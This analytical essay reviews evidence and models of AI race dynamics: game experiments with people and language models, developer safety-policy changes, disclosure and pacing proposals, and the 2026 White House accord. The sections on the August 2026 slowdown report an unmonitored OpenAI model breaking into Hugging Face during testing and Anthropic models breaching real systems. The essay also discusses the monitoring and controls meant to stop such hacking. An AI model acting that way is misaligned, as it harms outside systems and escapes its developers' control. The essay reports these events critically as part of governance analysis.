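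The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results. Its players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that people respond to risk when it is very low. But 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, and the difference in unsafe choices was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics.

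The experimenters found the effect of falling behind, which gives the article its title, in patterns they looked for after their prediction had failed. The strongest pattern was that players tended to copy each other. After a rival's unsafe choice, a typical player's chance of choosing unsafe development in the next round would rise from 50 to about 65 per cent.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safety, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations showed no clear effect of position. Players also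 get ahead by making unsafe choices, so their position is partly a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Giving one player in each pair a random head start would remove this problem.

Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. A group of solo players with the same choices and the same risk of a setback would provide that comparison.

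### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for Google's three models. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average.

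Each model also tended to play similarly from game to game. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. A model's average may therefore describe nearly every game it plays, even though the average for people covers a wide range of individuals.

The models were very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as the most risk-loving of six types, instead of the least, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers didn't test the seven models they compared with people on this, but a smaller Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly and only 17 per cent of those about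 expected payoffs. Results from using language models as stand-ins for company executives are therefore likely to depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

The same researchers ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so this is only weak evidence against the abstract models in which more developers raise the risk.

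The small stakes in all of these games limit what they can show about firms. A human player risked a bonus of a few pounds, and a setback harmed nobody else, whereas an AI company risks billions of dollars and other people's safety. People with little to lose may be more reckless than a company, or less reckless because they also have little to win. The 56 per cent figure therefore does not indicate how often companies cut corners.

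The experiment is better evidence about how incentives affect behaviour. Participants passed a test on the rules and could see their exact position and risk, yet they responded weakly to a large change in that risk. Companies employ analysts and may calculate more carefully, but modellers who assume this should have evidence for it. Repeating the experiment with larger prizes and with staff from AI companies would be a first step towards getting that evidence.

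### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort without seeing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average.

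Company teams almost always raced when research was public. They told governments how important safety was, but often left their own safety research until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

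These stories include events that the 2016 race model leaves out, such as sabotage. Several teams also often finished together, and a separate dice roll then determined whether each system was safe. One failure was enough for a bad ending. If two systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is only 64 per cent, so it isn't enough for the winner to be careful.

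The recollections are weak evidence about real races, though. They come from three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the article with one other colleague. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. They had also exchanged lessons for years, so their memories are not independent. The fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, asked each of them to write down answers separately before they compared notes. This made it harder for one person to dominate the discussion, but it couldn't recover details that nobody had recorded.

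The rules also encourage racing. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. Players may therefore race often mainly because they understand the game. When a session ends the same day, a team also has little reason to hold back a finished system, because it may not get a later turn to use it.

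Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They also report that in at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Many of these players would have known the arguments against racing, but they raced anyway. This is the most interesting result, but only four games were for AI companies, and the other players may have been acting out the ruthless company they imagined. The game would be a much better test if researchers recorded decisions as they happened and randomly assigned groups different victory conditions.

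### AI developers as a contemporary case

Outsiders have to piece together the conduct of real developers from leaks, published policies and announcements.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. GPT-4 had received six months of testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the report drew on accounts from eight people. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one tester's description of the shorter schedule as "reckless". These articles all rely on the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

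OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. A few days might well be enough to test a small update, but The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had done some specialised testing for dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, only on older and less capable models. Faster testing doesn't explain why newer models were left out of those tests. Competition could also be the reason OpenAI was releasing models so often, and therefore the reason it needed faster tests.

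In the same update, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements in response to a rival. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets safeguards for its most capable models, allows this if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and must judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

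OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit the value of its own safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing criminals who can already get help from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, because a second uncontrolled system can still do harm when one already exists.

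The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage. Suppose three companies have safety levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the first two have this requirement. They could lower their levels to just above 0.5, but no further unless the third company lowered its own.

The provision is strong evidence that rivals influence OpenAI's safety policy, because the company itself wrote it. But it concerns how careful rivals are, while the usual race argument is about how close they are. It also permits OpenAI to reduce safeguards but doesn't show that the company has. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026.

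In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Competition is an obvious possible explanation, because a company loses more by pausing when its rivals are close. Anthropic may instead have concluded that a pause by one company would achieve too little, which is roughly what Gan's model implies. In that case it was still responding to its rivals, but not necessarily because it feared losing to them. In November Anthropic decided to delay its next flagship model, which shows that it was still willing to slow down without a formal commitment.

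OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is also evidence that companies will accept delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background. During a test, an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might meet its threshold for "critical" hacking ability, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human help.

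*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

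OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was keeping a commitment to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident and needed to prevent another. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied the changes were solely a response to the break-in. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to be careful, because a model that can attack other companies can attack OpenAI's own systems. Race models with a shared hazard predict restraint in this situation.

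The accident itself is harder to interpret. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. If so, the cause was a mistaken belief, but monitoring uses computing power, and competition may have given OpenAI a reason to save that power for models that seemed more dangerous. Two months later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government measures to "shift incentives" so that safety could keep up, which suggests that the company doesn't think present incentives are enough.

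Different records would help to separate competition from the other explanations in each case.

| Decision | Would suggest that competition was the cause | Would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests | Managers cut a longer test plan after learning of a rival's release | Testers completed the same checks in less time |
| OpenAI's provision on rivals | Drafts discuss losing customers to less careful companies | Drafts discuss only whether safeguards would still prevent harm |
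| Anthropic's removed commitments | It dropped commitments that could delay it and kept the rest | It dropped commitments that would have caused no delay |
| OpenAI's missing monitoring | Staff proposed it, and managers refused because of the delay | Nobody thought the model was capable of escaping |
| OpenAI's slowdown | Training resumed early because a rival had released a model | Training resumed once the models passed tests fixed in advance |

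In the last row, competition would explain why the slowdown ended, but not why it began. A company might be willing to pause but still cut the pause short when a rival moved.

These episodes aren't a fair sample of what developers do. Leaks usually come from employees who think their company is behaving badly, while companies announce the decisions that make them look responsible. Most of the episodes also involve OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about Meta or xAI. The episodes show that rivals affect safety policy and that companies sometimes accept delay, but counting examples of each would not show which is more common.

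### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can compare the models that companies have released, but the race also depends on unreleased ones. The Hugging Face break-in showed the public some of what an unreleased system could do. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic said that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal. Without such disclosures, nobody outside can tell how far apart the leading developers are, and the developers may not know either. Most abstract models of the race assume that each developer knows at least its own capability, but OpenAI misjudged its own model.

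Spending on safety is almost as hard to observe. Even a company that wanted to publish a total would have to decide what to count, because work that stops a model from ignoring instructions also makes it more useful to customers.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a 12-month project needed this monitoring throughout and computing power were its only limit, it would take 14.4 months. Real projects include work that the monitoring doesn't cover, so this one precaution should delay them less. OpenAI also said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, but gave no figure for them. The 20 per cent estimate doesn't measure how much danger the monitoring removes, which a modeller would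 also need to know to work out the trade-off between safety and speed.

With better figures, modellers could *estimate* their parameters, which means working them out from data with a known margin of error. The most useful figures would be:

- how each company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers;
- how long it planned to test each model, how long it actually did, and which tests it dropped;
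- when each model first reached its main capabilities inside the company, which would reveal the real leads;
- how much delay each safeguard caused and how many incidents it caught;
- how many customers changed supplier after each release.

The last of these could test the value of a head start, the fitted number in Gan's calibration. If a company released a model three months before a rival released an equally good one, and the two then competed for contracts, the first company should win about 56 per cent of them on Gan's formula at the main value of 0.075 a month. It should win only about 51 per cent at 0.01, the value that goes with a smaller chance of catastrophe. Distinguishing between these two rates would take records of at least several hundred contracts. AI companies have far more customers than that, but today's customers may value a head start less than customers would during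 the takeoff that Gan describes.

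## How each method is used to argue for governance proposals

A finding about races supports a governance proposal only when combined with a premise about how developers would respond to the proposal. For example, someone who shows that a narrow lead makes developers careless could argue for widening the lead or for sharing the benefits of winning, with a different premise for each. Critics can often challenge the premise without disputing the finding.

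### Proposals that start from models

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any extreme profits, to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues argue that it could also reduce danger, since sharing the profits lowers the effective enmity between companies.

Suppose two companies with enmity 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80 per cent as much as their own profits. A safe victory is then worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser, so the companies behave as if enmity were 0.56. If capabilities are publicly known and range from 0 to 1, the model's formulas show the risk of disaster falling from 0.67 to 0.45. The expected payoff for a company that doesn't yet know its own capability rises from 0.17 to 0.36, even though it has pledged half the prize.

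This works only if the companies care about the causes. If they thought the donations worthless, the winner would get 0.5 and the loser nothing, and the companies would behave exactly as before. The companies must also believe the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worried that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. Bova and colleagues reply that companies gain so much from the clause that they have a strong incentive to find a way to make it credible, though this doesn't guarantee that such a way exists.

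Governments could instead change the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that, among evenly matched developers, a higher price improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than safety. If it raises safety faster, a tax on computing power would make AI more dangerous. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, but that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. A government would therefore have to judge how much more careful one company is than the others, and every company would have a reason to exaggerate its own caution.

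Advocates of having fewer developers can cite Gan's calibration, in which the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 75 per cent with three. However, each lab in that model has its own computing power, which is lost if the lab closes. The figures therefore apply to closing a lab, whereas a merger would leave one company with the computing power of two. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits a merger better because it keeps the industry's total resources fixed. The main reason to hesitate about reducing the number of developers is what a single dominant developer might do with its power, which neither model includes.

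The argument for pacing relies on Fudenberg and Koh's result that rivals can restrain each other if each can see the other speed up and respond in time. It also holds only if companies believe that racing is dangerous to them. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is moderate, so companies may need some public commitment or rule to move them from racing to restraint.

### Proposals that start from history

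The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. People who want a similar agency for AI assume that dangerous AI, like nuclear weapons, requires something scarce that inspectors can count. Advanced chips are the best candidate, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips every year, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips they considered dangerous. The IAEA also has a mixed record. Before 1991 it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret weapons programme.

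CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954, is the usual precedent for a joint AI laboratory. It shows that recent enemies can share expensive equipment and publish what they find. But its founding convention excludes military work, and Britain and France continued their own nuclear weapons programmes while they were members. A joint AI laboratory would end a race only if its members closed their competing projects, and no member of CERN had to give up anything comparable.

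The boldest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it never took effect.

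Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in 2021 for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that the support may be weak or cynical. They also thought secrecy had been important and perhaps harmful. Before Hiroshima, very few people knew enough to discuss how to control the bomb. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada made Americans more suspicious while their government was working out its proposal.

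The order of the steps seems to be the most useful lesson for AI. The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. If the United States had then refused to disarm, the Soviet Union would have had little to threaten it with. An agreement that asked Chinese developers to stop first would have the same weakness. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan, whatever the order of its steps.

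### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager use a model to look for a bargain that doesn't have this weakness. If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stay out of the race, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the payments come in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to be caught, and the laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader shares technical discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

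When finishing first brings large gains, the pact can work only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't force the leader into a deal, and one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. American developers seem to be some months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows whether that gap is the right size for a pact, because the model doesn't measure the gap in months.

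Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and in return get help with civilian nuclear technology. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They attribute this partly to the civilian help and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. Critics think the help has also spread knowledge useful for weapons.

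The same criticism is more serious for AI. A country can run a power station without the equipment for making bomb material, so the leader can share power stations and withhold that equipment. But a discovery that makes an AI system better at medicine or programming may also bring its owner closer to the system that the pact was supposed to prevent. The proposal therefore depends on finding AI discoveries that are valuable enough to trade but don't help with the dangerous kind of AI.

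### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* adapts nuclear deterrence to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to disable the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. The argument combines a game-theoretic claim, that no state gains by starting a project that others will destroy, with a historical claim that a similar fear helped prevent nuclear war.

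Deterrence in AI requires states to notice in time that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding because it is usually clear that a missile attack has happened once the missiles have landed. Progress in AI happens inside computers, so it is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile, and American officials misjudged even the number of Soviet missiles. A state that made a similar mistake about AI might attack a project that was no threat to it.

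Past sabotage has also had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep the country from getting nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack instead led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. If she is right, an attack on a data centre could turn an open AI project into a secret one, which would make later deterrence harder.

### Should developers tell each other what their systems can do?

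The models differ on whether the leading companies would be safer if they told each other how capable their unreleased systems are, instead of having to guess.

In the 2016 model with enmity 1 and capabilities up to 1, a leader with a capability of 0.8 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it learns that the rival is at 0.3, it can raise its safety to 0.5, but if the rival is at 0.7, it has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead. Disclosure therefore raises safety if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader and lowers it if the rival is closer than that. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so on this model they should probably keep their capabilities private. The advice is less clear in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where luck makes small differences in capability matter less.

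Fudenberg and Koh's model supports openness about what AI systems can do, because developers in it hold back only if they can see when a rival speeds up. Announcing a system's capabilities reveals a company's position in the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that labs slow down if they all publish at once, but this concerns a different policy, in which labs publish how they built their systems and so give away their leads. The paper also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read anything the labs published.

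The missile gap is the obvious historical argument for disclosure, since the Americans built up their forces partly because they didn't know how few missiles the Soviets had. But the race continued after they learned the truth in 1961, and they went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly declared that American nuclear forces were far superior. The following year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. One of several reasons historians give is that he wanted a quick way to make up for a weakness he could no longer hide. Disclosure may therefore make the side that is behind more reckless, even if it calms the side that is ahead.

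Secrecy in the Second World War helped to keep the Americans racing to build an atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out, but it may also have kept the Germans from trying harder. Ignorance of a rival's progress seems to encourage a race when rivals overestimate each other, and may discourage one when they underestimate each other.

Several facts about AI would help to decide between these arguments.

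| Fact | Would favour disclosure | Would favour secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| What companies now believe about rivals | They overestimate them | They underestimate them |
| The real gap | One company is far ahead | The leaders are almost level |
| How fast a company can change course | Within weeks | Only after a long training run |
| Whether anyone can check a disclosure | Independent evaluators can test the system | Companies can bluff, as Khrushchev did |
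| What a disclosure gives away | Only what the system can do | Clues about how to build it |

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 suggests that a company can change course quickly if it wants to. There is much less evidence about the first row, because companies rarely say what they believe about each other's unreleased systems. They also have reason to exaggerate their own progress when raising money.

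More limited disclosure might avoid some of the conflict. Companies could show their systems to an independent evaluator, who would tell the companies only whether any of them had passed an agreed limit. Each company would then learn if a rival broke the agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh's mechanism requires, but not exactly how close the race was.

### The calls for pacing in September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are good subjects for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

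AI researchers had been warning about AI in the days before his essay. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that even worried developers were afraid to slow down because competitors could get ahead. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

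Even companies that accepted Hubinger's estimate might choose to race. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. In the earlier numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms prefer pacing only if the risk is above about 5 per cent a year, or 40 per cent over a decade. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits, not other people's lives. The example's growth rates are invented, but the reasoning supports Amodei's view that governments have to be involved.

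Amodei changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
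- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step would provide some of the mutual observation that pacing requires in the models. The second resembles Gan's common rule, and the third is the hardest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake, and that he also supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

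The plan assumes that companies would learn something useful in the extra time. Gan's calibration also assumes this, since it has a 12-month pause cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If the labs in Gan's model learned nothing from safety research, they would not slow down even under a common rule, because each extra month would only prolong their exposure to danger. Amodei's case therefore depends at least as much on his claim about what researchers can learn from current models as on his claim about the race.

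Other company leaders partly agreed with him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do less than pacing, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from developing the technology too far ahead of safety research, and the system that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

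### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point about commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company might well welcome a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI has raised 20 billion dollars to speed up its own development.

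Whether pacing would have this effect depends on its design. Gan's common rule doesn't change relative positions, so a real company that began with a lead would probably keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes pauses until its rival catches up. Anthropic's willingness to accept a rule requiring such pauses would be better evidence of its sincerity than the essay is.

Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, began to support international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and some Europeans suspected that American companies wanted a commercial advantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 still led to a successful phase-out of the chemicals. Governments had agreed to it and backed it with trade restrictions, so DuPont's motives mattered less than they would have in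 a voluntary scheme.

Some critics want to go further than pacing. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. A ban would slow the race and also remove the prize for winning it. But governments would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence and detect secret projects, which are similar to the problems with Baruch's plan.

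### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary agreement. It asks each company to set up four layers of protection:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed;
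3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The wording is weaker than this list suggests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of national security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. But the text also contains the phrase "committed to doing this", which Gan quotes, and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

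According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer by hiring a lenient auditor to run an easy test. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they will have. Not every large AI company signed the accord, either. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

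The public may learn little from the audits, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. The public may also learn little from the government's own reviews. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked him on 9 September to publish the framework for these reviews.

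The accord does not limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much capability research to do and gains as much as before from arriving early. More safety work would reduce the danger, but the labs would partly offset this by going faster. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 59 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 68 per cent.

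When the labs in Gan's model spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the risk is 54 per cent. They put the other 75 per cent into capability research, which leaves none for customers. A real company with investors to satisfy couldn't do this, so the model probably overstates how much labs would speed up in response to a large safety requirement.

Gan's conclusion about speed also follows from an assumption. In the model, safety work uses computing power but never interrupts capability research. In reality, an auditor might find a fault so serious that the company had to stop training until it had fixed it. This is plausible, since OpenAI held up its largest planned training run in August 2026 for safety reasons. The accord asks companies to fix the problems they find, but it doesn't require them to stop work in the meantime. It could therefore slow a company that takes its audits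 seriously but would have little effect on one that doesn't, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

### What earlier voluntary agreements add

The closest precedent for the 2026 accord is the set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of these called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord leaves the same questions open.

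Companies have kept such promises unevenly. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared the public conduct of the 16 companies that eventually joined the 2023 commitments with what they had promised. The companies averaged only about 50 per cent overall, and 17 per cent for protecting the files that contain their trained models. The second score may be too low, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

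The chemical industry provides a longer record. American manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside audits or real penalties. The accord would improve on it by adding auditors, but it would not add penalties.

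A nuclear example is more encouraging. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares the results in front of their chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits it with a large improvement in safety. The companies knew that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so they shared a hazard much like the one in Gan's model. They also had a regulator that could close a dangerous plant. But most of them sold electricity in separate regions and weren't competing with each other for a prize. Gan's model would predict more restraint in such an industry, so this success doesn't contradict its pessimistic prediction about AI labs.

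Physicists kept their results from Germany, and biologists paused work on new DNA techniques. Both cases are evidence against the general claim that pledges never hold. But the scientists mostly worked at universities, so the cases are weak evidence about companies competing for customers.

Commercial rivals can also cooperate to hold back a technology, though not always one that the public would want held back. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used regular technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros in total, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement.

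Gan's model can't represent this danger, because the labs in it never bargain over safety. The White House Accord's only firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could spread good practice, as the nuclear institute's do, or they could let the companies agree on a standard that inconveniences none of them. The accord doesn't provide for published minutes or an outside regulator's attendance, which would make the second outcome less likely.
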